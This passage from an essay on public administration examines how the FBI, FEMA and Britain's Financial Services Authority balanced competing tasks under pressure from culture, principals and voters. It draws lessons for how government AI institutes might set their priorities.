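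Dale Watson, the first head of the bureau's new Counterterrorism Division, tried to make office heads answer for their work on terrorism. In 2000 he began grading each office red, yellow or green on its ability to deal with terrorism, and the grades counted in the heads' performance reviews. According to Zegart, all 56 offices were still red in September 2001, while the Commission says that almost every office was below "maximum capacity". The grades had not changed the work, which suggests that the old statistics were not the only obstacle. But the scheme had run for only a year, and the office heads had told Watson that they lacked the analysts, linguists and technical experts to carry it out. Watson also thought the bureau might have to hand much of its drug work to the Drug Enforcement Administration to free agents for counterterrorism, and most managers opposed this.

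The search for two of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, shows how these habits affected a single decision. On 23 August 2001 FBI headquarters learned that both men were probably in the United States. The analyst who requested a search thought it urgent enough to telephone New York before she had finished the paperwork. But she marked it "routine", the lowest level, because she and her colleagues assumed that criminal investigations came before intelligence ones. Until June, the New York squad that dealt with bin Laden had kept all but one of its agents on past attacks, and the remaining agent called himself the squad's "leper". The squad gave the search to a second intelligence agent, who had just finished his first year in the bureau and had never led such an investigation. On the night of the attacks another New York agent had the bureau's information centre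 search public records for al-Mihdhar's name, and within hours he found the correct address in San Diego.

### Laws, budgets and hindsight

Defenders of the bureau point to legal limits on sharing intelligence. A 1978 law let the FBI get special warrants to watch foreign agents, and courts interpreted it to require that the main purpose of the surveillance be gathering foreign intelligence. Officials worried that judges might throw out a criminal case if prosecutors had steered the surveillance. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that required agents to tell prosecutors about signs of serious crime but forbade prosecutors to direct or control an intelligence investigation. People called this separation "the wall".

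Zegart replies that the legal barriers were low, and that agents thought they were higher because they were used to protecting evidence for trial. In August 2001 the analyst, her supervisor and an FBI lawyer all wrongly believed that the law did not allow a full criminal investigation to find al-Mihdhar. But people outside the bureau had encouraged this belief. The Commission's staff found that the Justice Department and the surveillance court had interpreted the rules more and more strictly over the years. From December 1999 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, also marked all its bin Laden reports with a warning that criminal investigators could see the contents only with permission.

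The bureau was also cautious because of its past. Until 1971 it ran a covert programme against domestic organisations and dissidents, and it spied on Martin Luther King. After these abuses were exposed, the share of Americans with a highly favourable view of the FBI fell from 84% to 37%, and the bureau closed its Domestic Intelligence Division. Attorneys general then issued guidelines that restricted how agents could investigate possible terrorists, and some agents may have avoided legitimate work for fear of infringing religious or political freedom. The preference for criminal cases was thus partly the result of a political settlement, and the bureau's culture then preserved it. However, none of these rules required the bureau to bar analysts from promotion or to assign twice as many agents to drug enforcement as to terrorism.

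Freeh blamed a lack of money. He testified that the bureau had a "very effective" counterterrorism programme given its resources (Salon, 2004), and he told the Commission's staff how hard it was to ask office heads for more counterterrorism work without giving them more resources. Reno agreed that the bureau never seemed to have enough, but she said that Freeh seemed unwilling to move resources from areas such as violent crime. Zegart found that Congress gave the FBI more for counterterrorism than the president had requested in five of the seven fiscal years from 1995 to 2001. Reno's argument is stronger, because a director can move agents between subjects even when the budget is fixed.

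Elected politicians and their appointees still gave the bureau little reason to change. Zegart counted the words in ten congressional hearings on the FBI's budget between 1997 and September 2001. Of about 139,000 words, 118 were "terrorism" or "counterterrorism". In May 2001 the Justice Department sent its agencies a memo that made gun violence and drug trafficking priorities for their 2003 budgets. Watson said he almost fell out of his chair when he saw that it did not mention counterterrorism. On 10 September Attorney General John Ashcroft rejected the acting director's appeal for more counterterrorism money, although he had told Congress in May that the department had no higher priority than protecting citizens from terrorist attacks. Before the attacks, the bureau's culture and most of the signals from its political principals favoured criminal cases, so the record of those years cannot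 show which mattered more.

Hindsight weakens part of Zegart's argument. She lists 12 opportunities that the FBI had to follow leads to the plot and says that it missed every one. But anyone who compiles such a list after a successful attack will find only missed opportunities, because an opportunity that agents had used well enough might have stopped the attack. Some items are also debatable, such as the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who later admitted belonging to al Qaeda. Zegart counts it as a mistake because surveillance might have revealed more, but it kept him off an aeroplane. The FBI had also prevented attacks before. In 1993 it reactivated an informant to stop a plan to blow up New York tunnels and other landmarks. The informant had once infiltrated the group, which gave agents known suspects to arrest.

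The evidence from before the attacks is more persuasive because it does not depend on hindsight. It includes the training timetable, the awards and the ban on promoting analysts. Bryant's team also described most of the weaknesses in writing more than three years before the attacks.

### After the attacks

In May 2002 the new director, Robert Mueller, made counterterrorism and counterintelligence the bureau's top two priorities. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reports that he formally moved more than 500 agents from criminal work to terrorism-related programmes. The department's *Casework* audit data, in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Statement on Management Controls* (2003), and later figures that The Washington Times (2004) took from another of its reports give the actual use of agents:

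| Period | Agents on terrorism-related work | Agents on other work | Terrorism share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2000 | 2,127 | 6,902 | 24% |
| Fiscal 2001 | 2,287 | 6,522 | 26% |
| June 2002 | 4,686 | 4,020 | 54% |
| Fiscal 2003 | 3,656 | 5,245 | 41% |

The terrorism-related category appears to include work against foreign spies and computer intrusion, so it is wider than the Commission's count of 1,300 agents. The two sources may also define the category slightly differently. Part of the jump in 2002 presumably came from investigating the attacks, which was the kind of work agents had always done, but the share in 2003 was still well above its old level. Field offices that year used 30% more agents on terrorism than headquarters had allocated, whereas before the attacks they had moved agents off terrorism work. Funded posts for organised crime and drugs fell by a third between 2000 and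 2003.

The rest of the bureau changed more slowly. A year after the attacks Bruce Gebhardt, its second-in-command, wrote that he was "amazed and astounded" that some offices were still not following Mueller's order. In June 2003 the GAO, Congress's auditor, praised the leadership's commitment in *FBI Reorganization* but found that the bureau still lacked a comprehensive plan for the transformation. A 2004 field office report found analysts still doing clerical work. In 2005 a presidential commission judged the bureau "still far from having the strong analytic capability that is required". That year Mueller also abandoned a $170 million electronic case system that did not work.

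Zegart concluded in 2007 that further adaptation was close to impossible. That is stronger than her evidence allows, because six years is a short time to replace a generation of managers. The figures on agents also weaken the strongest version of the cultural explanation, in which staff refuse a new task. After the September 2001 attacks and a direct order, thousands of agents moved to terrorism work within a year. The bureau took much longer to change how they worked and which colleagues they respected.

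### What this predicts for AI institutes

An AI institute has no Hoover and no field offices, and its staff have had only a few years to form habits. Its culture should therefore be weaker than the FBI's, and its first hires should matter a great deal. They bring their profession's standards for good work and sit on the panels that choose the next recruits, much as agents with a background in criminal cases went on to run the field offices. If most of them are machine-learning researchers, they may measure success by whether other researchers respect their tests, as agents measured it by convictions. Criminologists or discrimination lawyers who join later could end up like the bureau's analysts, useful for other people's projects and unlikely to run their own.

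On this reasoning, a new title such as "security" should change an institute's tasks very little unless its leaders also change whom they hire and promote. A minister might still move the staff to a new subject, as Mueller did, but the staff would probably keep their old methods. Researchers told to work on fraud would probably test whether a model can write convincing scam messages before they asked banks how victims lose their money. This reasoning would overstate the founding profession's influence if the same staff took up new subjects and new methods within a few months, or if people from another field soon held the senior research posts.

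## The US disaster agency: nuclear war, hurricanes and terrorism

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates federal help when a disaster overwhelms state and local services. President Carter created it in 1979, and its main concern has since moved from nuclear war to hurricanes and floods, then to terrorism, and partly back to natural disasters after Hurricane Katrina. Its core duties have stayed largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*. FEMA's principals changed their priorities several times, so their influence is easier to see than at the FBI.

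### Four ways to steer an agency

Economists and political scientists describe a president and an agency as a principal and an agent. The principal wants something done and the agent does it, but their aims differ and the agent knows more about the work. The supervisor in the two-task model of OSHA had this problem and could only adjust rewards, but presidents and legislatures have other tools.

Politicians can appoint a director, who then chooses deputies and interprets vague laws. Through the budget they can expand one duty and cut another, or add a duty without adding money, which leaves less for the staff's existing work. Reorganisation changes whom the director reports to and which committees of Congress oversee the agency. Politicians can also set procedures, the rules that staff must follow whenever they act. Until 1993, for example, FEMA could spend civil defence money on natural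 disasters only if this did not "detract from attack-related civil defense preparedness". This clause let Congress keep nuclear war first without checking individual decisions. *Regulatory Pluralism*, a working paper on administrative law, notes that scholars widely accept the theory of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) that procedures are Congress's main means of control.

Roberts (2004), in *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, thinks such theories explain weak agencies well but strong ones badly. He argues that an agency with a good enough reputation among politicians and the public can resist its principals, citing FEMA after September 2001 as an example. He used archives and interviews with 23 current or former senior FEMA staff and emergency managers. The interviewees knew the agency well, but many had a professional stake in how it worked in the 1990s.

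### Civil defence, 1948 to 1992

Federal planners first imagined a civil defence organisation that would deal with every kind of disaster. A 1948 report to the defence secretary proposed one that would be useful in natural disasters even if war never came. Then the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the Korean War began, and preparation for nuclear attack crowded out preparation for other disasters. Interest in civil defence faded in the 1970s, when Soviet missiles could arrive within minutes, and Congress held funding to about $100 million a year.

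Ronald Reagan revived civil defence. In 1981 he put FEMA under Louis Giuffrida, a former National Guard officer who had run a counterterrorism training centre for him in California. Giuffrida asked the agency's lawyer whether he could rename it the Office of Civil Defense, but he could not. A colleague recalled that he wanted a "junior CIA or FBI". FEMA proposed a programme of education and evacuation planning that would cost $4.2 billion over seven years. That was $600 million a year, about six times the annual civil defence budget of the 1970s, though inflation accounts for part of the difference.

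Congress had also acted to revive the civil defence programme, amending the law in 1980 while Carter was still president. Congressional support later weakened, and other officials checked Giuffrida's ambitions. His deputy had written a memo on placing the country under martial law in a national crisis, with FEMA in control. In August 1984 Attorney General William French Smith objected to making FEMA an "emergency czar". Giuffrida resigned the next year after a federal investigation of alleged fraud and mismanagement.

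The emphasis on war outlasted him. In 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, about 38% of FEMA's staff and 27% of its budget (about $100 million) still served national security emergencies such as nuclear attack, according to the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that studied FEMA for Congress. The budget figure leaves out the disaster relief fund, so the security share of FEMA's total spending was smaller. Some 1,900 of FEMA's 3,000 full-time employees held security clearances.

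This is hard to explain if agencies drift towards harms that people can see. Floods, fires and hurricanes harmed people throughout the 1980s, and work on floods and fires had organised supporters outside the government. Roberts found that work on civil defence and terrorism had significant support only within the bureaucracy and on congressional committees. That support was enough to keep both on the agenda for a decade.

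### Hurricane Andrew and James Lee Witt

Before Hurricane Andrew reached Florida in August 1992, FEMA had secured a disaster declaration and sent communications equipment. But the storm also hit the local police, fire crews and emergency managers, leaving nobody to assess the damage. State officials kept asking what the county needed, and local officials did not know. Three days later the county's emergency director asked at a press conference, "Where the hell is the cavalry on this one?" President Bush, who was campaigning for re-election, sent nearly 20,000 troops and put his transport secretary in charge.

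GAO's *Disaster Management* (1993) reported doubts about whether FEMA could handle such catastrophes and whether it had learned anything from earlier ones. The Academy blamed the national security staff, saying they would not lend their advanced communications and transport equipment for hurricanes for fear of exposing it to an enemy. William Cumming, a lawyer at FEMA from its creation until 1999, disputed this. He told Roberts that the agency had allowed such loans since 1984, and that its real problem was having too little money and too few people to do both jobs.

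Bill Clinton chose James Lee Witt, a former county judge and emergency services director from Arkansas, to repair the agency. Witt abolished the directorate that ran the national security work and reassigned more than 100 of its staff. Nearly 40% of employees with security clearances lost them. Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act in 1994. The $146 million authorised by the act and $50 million in other defence-related funds went to programmes for natural disasters or all hazards. The total is larger than the Academy's $100 million, probably because the act had also paid for work useful in any disaster. Witt also set up a directorate for mitigation, which means reducing damage before a disaster happens, for example by strengthening buildings.

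Witt called his approach "all hazards". Staff would prioritise programmes useful in every emergency, such as warning and evacuation, over those for only one type. In practice this favoured natural disasters. Chemical attacks and nuclear accidents need specialised preparation and seldom happen, so the common skills were mostly those needed for floods and storms. "I say he reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others," one longtime employee told Roberts. FEMA responded to more than 500 emergencies and major disasters in the 1990s, and Witt liked to point out that only two involved terrorism.

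FEMA also declined an offer to train local emergency crews for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. A former civil defence official said he had asked Witt twice, and he thought Witt refused because FEMA lacked the resources. If so, Witt resembled the FBI leaders who turned down money for narcotics work. Witt, however, said he had asked Attorney General Janet Reno to transfer the Justice Department's training office to FEMA, but she refused.

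Both the theory of principals and the theory of visible harms can explain this period. Roberts credits Witt, because Clinton left the details to him and Congress gave FEMA no new mandate. But Witt had his job because Clinton wanted the hurricane response fixed, and he could move the defence money only because Congress had lost interest in civil defence. Giuffrida and Witt read much the same vague laws and drew opposite conclusions about what FEMA was for, so a president's choice of director seems to have mattered more than the wording of the laws.

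### Terrorism and the merger

George W. Bush appointed his campaign manager, Joe Allbaugh, to run FEMA in 2001. On 8 May, four months before the September 11 attacks, Allbaugh re-created Giuffrida's Office of National Preparedness, in name at least, mainly to train local crews for terrorism. He also ended Project Impact, Witt's programme of grants to help communities prepare for disasters. An earthquake then struck Seattle, one of the programme's model communities, and the mayor said on national television that the programme had spared the city serious damage. Congress restored the money. The new office never grew as large or as powerful as Giuffrida's. The change of president had so far altered FEMA's direction only slightly.

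After the attacks, Congress and the president put FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, which opened in March 2003 and combined 22 agencies with nearly a quarter of a million employees. The White House and the department's secretary wanted a new national emergency plan written in the language of security. An aide to the secretary asked for a "battle book" that listed what to do in each type of disaster. State and local officials disliked the 53-page draft because it would have replaced terms and procedures they already used. The planners cut it to 11 pages that added terrorism to the existing all-hazards system. Roberts takes this as proof that FEMA's reputation protected its work.

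It protected the method but not other disasters' share of the money. The department ran its terrorism grants through a separate office outside FEMA, and its terrorism grants to states and some urban areas rose from about $91 million in fiscal 2001 to about $2.7 billion in fiscal 2003, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005). By July 2005 the department had awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments over four years, and GAO found that most of its grants for emergency crews went towards preparing for terrorism. Some of this spending helped with other disasters, since a radio or a fire engine is useful in a flood. Roberts himself worried in 2004 that most of the new money was useful only for terrorism and that FEMA's head no longer reported directly to the president.

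The department's written instructions covered a wider range of hazards than its spending did. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reported that Bush had ordered the department, in two 2003 directives, to help local crews prepare for all hazards, including natural disasters and accidents.

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, explain the merger as a means of control. Bush at first opposed a new department, then proposed one much larger than anyone else had suggested and pledged that it would need no extra money. The agencies therefore took on security duties without larger budgets and had to take resources from their older duties, which Cohen and colleagues call "legacy mandates". The Coast Guard, for example, also enforces environmental and safety rules. Legislators from both parties had tried to keep it out of the department to protect that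 work, and Cuéllar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* describes the constraints they had foreseen.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that the White House wanted to weaken some of these older duties, and they say the merger damaged even work that mattered for security. Their evidence of motive is indirect. Bush's aides had warned of the security risks, and the White House was willing to consider adding the nuclear power and aviation regulators, which would make little sense if security were the only aim. They concede that historians will have to settle how much of this anyone planned. They also say that Bush did not want to lose a major fight in Congress, which explains why he changed his mind but not why his department was so large.

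The merger also changed which politicians had influence over FEMA. Earlier research had found higher disaster spending in states with members of Congress on the agency's oversight committees. *The Political Economy of FEMA* found no such advantage between the merger and Hurricane Katrina, but states that were politically important to the president still had a higher rate of disaster declarations.

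### Katrina and the record as a whole

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, and critics blamed the department's preoccupation with terrorism for the slow response. That preoccupation cannot explain the state of the levees. After a hurricane in 1965, the federal government began a project to improve the city's flood protection and planned to finish it by 1978. It later moved the completion date to 1991 and then to 2008. Presidents of both parties had allowed delays long before al Qaeda became a major concern.

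In 2006 Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which reorganised FEMA again and required its head to have experience in emergency management. One section gave the president clearer authority to send help early, as GAO had suggested to Congress 13 years earlier. Congress also provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control.

| Shift | New principal | Event beforehand | Staff and money |
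|---|---|---|---|
| To nuclear war, 1981 | Reagan | No single disaster; growing tension with the Soviet Union | $4.2 billion plan; in 1993, 38% of staff and 27% of budget (without the relief fund) still on national security |
| To natural disasters, 1993–94 | Clinton | Hurricane Andrew | $196 million and over 100 staff moved from defence work |
| To terrorism, 2001–03 | Bush | September 11 attacks | Terrorism grants to states and cities up from $91 million to $2.7 billion, outside FEMA |
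| Partly back to natural disasters, 2005–06 | None | Hurricane Katrina | $3.6 billion for flood control |

The first and third shifts put a rare catastrophe ahead of the disasters that happen every year. The 1981 shift is better evidence of the White House's power because no attack had prompted it. Bush's appointee had already turned towards terrorism before the 2001 attacks, but the large sums came only afterwards, so the effects of the president's preference and the evidence of danger are hard to separate. In 2005 and 2006 priorities changed under the same president. Principals decided where the money went each time, though the timing often depended on a disaster.

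Presidents have also used simpler means than a merger. NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the second Trump administration's changes, accuses the department in *Death by a Thousand Cuts* of having "paralyzed" FEMA through "bureaucratic obstruction". In November 2025 the homeland security secretary and a Trump-appointed panel disagreed about the agency's future, according to Legal Planet's *Yes, Secretary Noem, We Really Do Need FEMA* (2025).

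### What voters reward

Elected officials have a reason to care which disasters an agency prepares for because, as Witt told the Senate, "disasters are political events". In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tried to measure the votes at stake. They combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with estimates of disaster damage and records of federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief meant money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, while preparedness meant money spent beforehand, such as on flood control or earthquake planning.

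Their basic equation for each county and election is:

V = α + β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V₋₁ + γ + η + u

V is the percentage of the vote that went to the president's party, and V₋₁ is its percentage at the previous election. D, R and P are damage, relief and preparedness over the preceding three years, each measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. γ accounts for whatever is constant about a county, η accounts for the national mood in that election year, α is a constant and u is the error. The estimates therefore come from changes within a county, compared with changes in other counties in the same year.

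In a version that also controls for earlier preparedness, the coefficient on relief was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person would gain the president's party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient on preparedness was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, so they could not distinguish its effect from zero.

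Healy and Malhotra then estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. Spending 1% more on it over two presidential terms was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next term. Preparedness cost $670 million over two terms on average, so 1% was $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the saving was $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. They also counted savings in later terms, because flood walls last beyond one term. They divided each later term's saving by 1.17 × 1.26 to account for interest of 4% a year and physical decay of 6% a year, which gave a total saving of about $15 for each dollar.

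The $15 estimate is uncertain. Their standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the $7.37. The estimate is also an average, and they note that the next project would probably save less than the best ones already built. Officials also do not choose counties at random, and controlling for past damage may not remove all the resulting bias. But even the bottom of the range exceeds a dollar. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

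Voters seemed to respond to money that reached them personally. Relief paid to individuals won votes, while relief for public purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would have rewarded more spending of that kind. They found little sign that voters forget preparedness spending, because it won no votes even when officials started and finished a project within one term. News coverage might explain part of the difference, but they had no data on it.

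FEMA's record in the 1990s fits this account closely. Federal relief spending rose from $7.20 a person in the three years before the 1992 election to $37.42 before the 1996 election, while preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants, rose from $1.00 to $1.11. Even under Witt, who believed in mitigation and had the president's support, the government spent less than five cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, natural disaster preparedness spending fell to $0.53 a person, which Healy and Malhotra attribute to the shift towards terrorism.

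The two periods when the agency put a rare catastrophe first fit this pattern less well. Reagan's civil defence programme gave voters no payments, and he backed it as part of his strategy against the Soviet Union. After September 2001 the government spent heavily on prevention, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that airport security differed from other prevention because passengers could see it. A president can therefore win credit for preparing for a catastrophe if the public already fears it and can see the precautions, but politicians may then spend too much on visible precautions.

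Katrina also shows that disaster relief does not always win votes. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the Republicans lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra think voters remembered the early failures they had seen on television. The disaster made preparedness popular for a while. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levees and other flood defences among the top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real decline was probably smaller.

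### Principals without disaster victims

All the work of an AI institute is preparedness in Healy and Malhotra's sense. The institute sends no payments to fraud victims or people rejected by a biased system, and voters don't see a weapon that nobody builds. Ministers and presidents should therefore gain few votes in ordinary times from work on either everyday harms or catastrophic risks, which leaves them free to follow their own convictions, their officials' advice or their foreign policy. This is one reason to expect priorities to change when the minister or president does. It also means a leader can put a rare catastrophe first, as Reagan did, without many voters asking for it.

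A serious incident should bring money and attention, probably for the harm the public has just seen. FEMA's experience suggests that this attention could fade within two or three years unless laws, staffing or budgets have changed to reflect the new priority. The White House can use all four tools on an institute inside a government department, like the US centre.

The merger suggests that if a government renames an institute and adds security duties without changing its budget, work on social harms should shrink even if no minister orders staff to stop it. That work is more likely to survive if the budget grows with the duties. Outside groups, such as companies or foreign governments that rely on its tests, could also defend an institute, as state and local emergency managers defended FEMA in 2003.

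## Britain's Financial Services Authority: consumer complaints and the banking crisis

State and local emergency managers defended FEMA's work on ordinary disasters after 2001, but hardly anyone outside Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) defended one of its main duties, noticing when a bank was heading for collapse. The FSA regulated almost all of British finance from 2001 to 2013. Customers who had bought unsuitable mortgages, pensions or insurance policies complained often and loudly. Bank collapses were so rare that the run on Northern Rock in September 2007 was the first on a British retail bank since Victorian times.

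The FSA was responsible for both "conduct" regulation, which covers how firms treat customers, and "prudential" regulation, which covers whether firms can survive losses. In the 2011 *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury*, Treasury minister Hoban noted that the FSA alone had covered everything from the soundness of the largest banks to the conduct of some 25,000 financial intermediaries.

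### Four objectives

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gave the FSA four objectives: market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. The Act defined market confidence as "maintaining confidence in the financial system". A bank run destroys that confidence, so the FSA could have put the soundness of banks first without a change in the law. The other three objectives were more concerned with everyday harms, and Parliament added financial stability to the list only in April 2010, through the *Financial Services Act 2010*.

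From 2001 the FSA's principles required firms to pay due regard to their customers' interests and treat them fairly. The FSA built on this with an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly. *How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages* (Gilad, 2012) examines the initiative from the firms' perspective. Many firms at first replied that they already treated customers fairly. The FSA also pursued individual firms for mis-selling. It fined the insurer Legal & General £1.1 million over endowment policies, which are investments meant to pay off a mortgage, but in 2005 a tribunal criticised the investigation and the insurer paid less in the end.

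In *The Turner Review* (2009), Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, wrote that the balance the agency had struck between conduct and prudential regulation looked "biased" towards conduct with hindsight, at least in banking. Staff checked that a bank had proper systems and procedures but seldom challenged its business strategy. When they vetted people for senior posts, they looked for past dishonesty more than for technical skill.

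The FSA put many skilled staff into one prudential project, the new international rules on bank capital known as Basel II. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Turner thought the project had drawn attention away from liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when its debts fall due. The House of Commons Treasury Committee similarly complained in *Banking Crisis* that the Basel rules had arguably made things worse by distracting leading experts. So Basel II, as well as conduct work, competed for supervisors' time. It also gave staff something definite to finish, a set of rules to negotiate and implement.

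### Eight meetings with Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle, borrowed much of its money from financial markets rather than from savers. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace that borrowing. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that the bank had received emergency support from the Bank of England. The next day, long queues formed outside branches and the bank's website crashed. The Treasury Committee, in *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* (2008), held the directors mainly responsible, but said the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to ensure that the bank would not endanger the wider system.

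The FSA's internal auditors examined how its staff had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. Supervisors held eight meetings with the bank in that time, none in 2005 and one in 2006, according to Moore's *The blame game* (2008). Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were telephone calls. The five largest retail banks had an average of 43 meetings over the comparable period. Until June 2006, a department that mainly dealt with insurers supervised Northern Rock. The bank then passed to a team whose only other major company was also an insurer. Three heads of department were responsible for it in turn, and none of them met the bank, according to the Birmingham Post's *FSA admits failings Northern Rock*. The FSA's chief executive told MPs that only three of its more than 2,000 staff worked permanently on the bank, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses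 grilled over Northern Rock*.

Some of this was carelessness. Pollock (2008), in *FSA's many failings*, notes that the auditors found agendas for five meetings but a typed record of only part of one. Supervisors had proposed a full review of the bank every two years, but their managers chose every three years. Other failings came from decisions about resources. The department for big banks lost 20 staff in four years while its workload grew, partly because of several large takeovers. The auditors feared that basic prudential work, such as that on liquidity, had been "squeezed out". On this evidence, mergers and staff losses did as much as consumer complaints to crowd out prudential work.

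The auditors acknowledged that Northern Rock was also an extreme case, and the FSA maintained that better supervision might not have changed the outcome. Evidence about a larger bank supports Turner's broader judgement. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) nearly collapsed in 2008 after helping to buy the Dutch bank ABN Amro. According to Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS*, the FSA concluded after its inquiry that it had been "too focused on conduct regulation" and that its prudential supervision of major banks had been inadequate.

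After Northern Rock failed, the FSA hired 280 more people, some of them specialists. Turner expected each major British bank to have 10 to 20 supervisors as a result, none permanently on site. An American bank the size of Citibank had more than 30 on-site examiners from one agency, plus others from two more. American banks failed anyway, so Turner doubted that staff numbers mattered most. The low figures for Northern Rock are good evidence of the FSA's priorities, but they do not prove that more visits would have saved the bank.

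### The same pressure on two regulators

In a second study, *Political pressures, organizational identity, and attention to tasks* (2015), published in *Public Administration*, Gilad compared the FSA with Israel's Supervisor of Banks, which is part of the country's central bank, to explain how an agency with several tasks divides its attention. Before the crisis, both regulators came under similarly strong public and political pressure to do more about firms' alleged mistreatment of customers, so outside pressure alone could not explain why they responded differently. Gilad found that each regulator's identity, its sense of what kind of organisation it was, shaped its response. The difference had important consequences for how closely each watched its banks' capital and liquidity.

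Turner's account of the FSA fits this explanation. Officials who saw themselves as guardians of consumers would take complaints about mis-selling as a reminder of their main job. A supervisor inside a central bank would probably treat them as secondary, because central bankers usually see stability as their job.

Gilad presents the comparison as an illustration of her model, and two cases cannot establish how often identity matters. The regulators also differed in ways unrelated to identity. Consumer protection was one of the FSA's legal objectives, and the FSA supervised thousands of small firms as well as the banks. The argument also risks circularity, because a scholar who infers an agency's identity from its behaviour cannot then use that identity to explain the behaviour. In her work on the FBI, Zegart could cite training hours and awards, which she observed separately from the agents'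 choice of cases. Still, Gilad's study is useful here because it holds roughly constant the force that looks strongest when the British case is considered alone.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Wilson's theory offers an explanation for why both regulators faced pressure about customers and not about capital. It distinguishes four kinds of politics according to who bears a policy's burdens and who gets its benefits.

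| | Benefits to a small group | Benefits to a large group |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs to a small group** | Interest-group politics: unions and companies fight over workplace safety rules | Entrepreneurial politics: car makers pay for safety features that protect all drivers |
| **Costs to a large group** | Client politics: airlines gain from limits on competition, and passengers pay slightly higher fares | Majoritarian politics: most people pay for state pensions and most expect to receive one |

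In client politics the agency hears mainly from those who gain, so it tends to serve them. In interest-group politics two organised sides watch it, and each complains when the other seems to be winning. In majoritarian politics nobody has much reason to lobby, and officials depend more on public opinion and the views of elected leaders. In entrepreneurial politics the people who would gain are too scattered to organise, while the companies that would pay are few and alert. Wilson thought such a policy passes only when someone, typically a campaigner or a politician, mobilises the public on behalf of those who would gain. The resulting agency may later face the industry alone, after the campaigner has moved on.

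Strict prudential rules are a case of entrepreneurial politics, because a few banks bear the costs while the benefits are spread across many households. Suppose that a banking crisis would cost each of 25 million households £10,000, and that a new rule would cut the chance of one from 2% a year to 1%. The rule is then worth £100 a year to each household, or £2.5 billion in total. If it costs ten banks £50 million each a year, the country gains five times what the banks lose. But each bank has a strong reason to lobby against a £50 million cost, and no household will campaign for a £100 benefit that it cannot see. These figures are invented, but the imbalance does not depend on the exact amounts.

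Someone with a worthless insurance policy knows that she was cheated and by which firm, and she can find others in the same position. The people whom a future crisis would ruin do not yet know who they are, so they cannot organise in the same way. Voters are a weak substitute for them, since Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded politicians for disaster relief but not for preparedness. British consumers also had official help in organising, because the law required the FSA to maintain a panel to represent them.

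In *The Interest Ecology of Finance*, Pagliari and Young measured how often groups opposed the financial industry when regulators were making policy. They found that few participants came from outside business and that the opposition was weak and disjointed. In Britain, fees from the firms it regulated funded the FSA, which later reported that it had worked against a backdrop of "political pressures for a 'light touch' regulatory regime" (quoted in MoneySavingExpert, 2011). No organised group pressed as hard for stricter regulation.

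### Who might stand in for future victims

Another body could have represented the people a crisis would hurt. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, and the American agency that guarantees bank deposits sends its own staff to examine large banks. Britain's deposit guarantee scheme had no standing fund, though in 2008 the Treasury Committee proposed one financed by the banks. The Treasury was the ultimate payer. In 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had together identified gaps in their ability to handle a failing bank, but according to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, a report by the NAO, which audits British government spending, they did not judge closing those gaps a priority.

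The Bank of England was another candidate because it had overall responsibility for financial stability. But it did not supervise individual banks, and the FSA assumed that the Bank would never let a lender run out of cash. Each could therefore regard the danger as partly the other's problem. The FSA's official consumer panel, the Financial Services Consumer Panel, might also have taken it up. The panel's response to Turner, *The Turner Review* (2009), covered deposit insurance, bankers' pay and risks to the whole system, but by then the crisis already had victims.

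Campaigners, professional experts and survivors of earlier disasters can act without a personal stake. British banking had few such survivors, because the last run on a retail bank was beyond living memory. That leaves the agency's own officials, who may guard against a disaster because they fear its consequences for themselves.

### The drug that made an agency's name

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has built a theory of regulation on this fear. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he defines an agency's reputation as the beliefs that its audiences hold about its abilities, role and obligations. Audiences include companies, doctors, politicians, journalists and the agency's own staff. A good reputation brings an agency freedom and deference, so officials try to protect it, above all in the work their agency is best known for.

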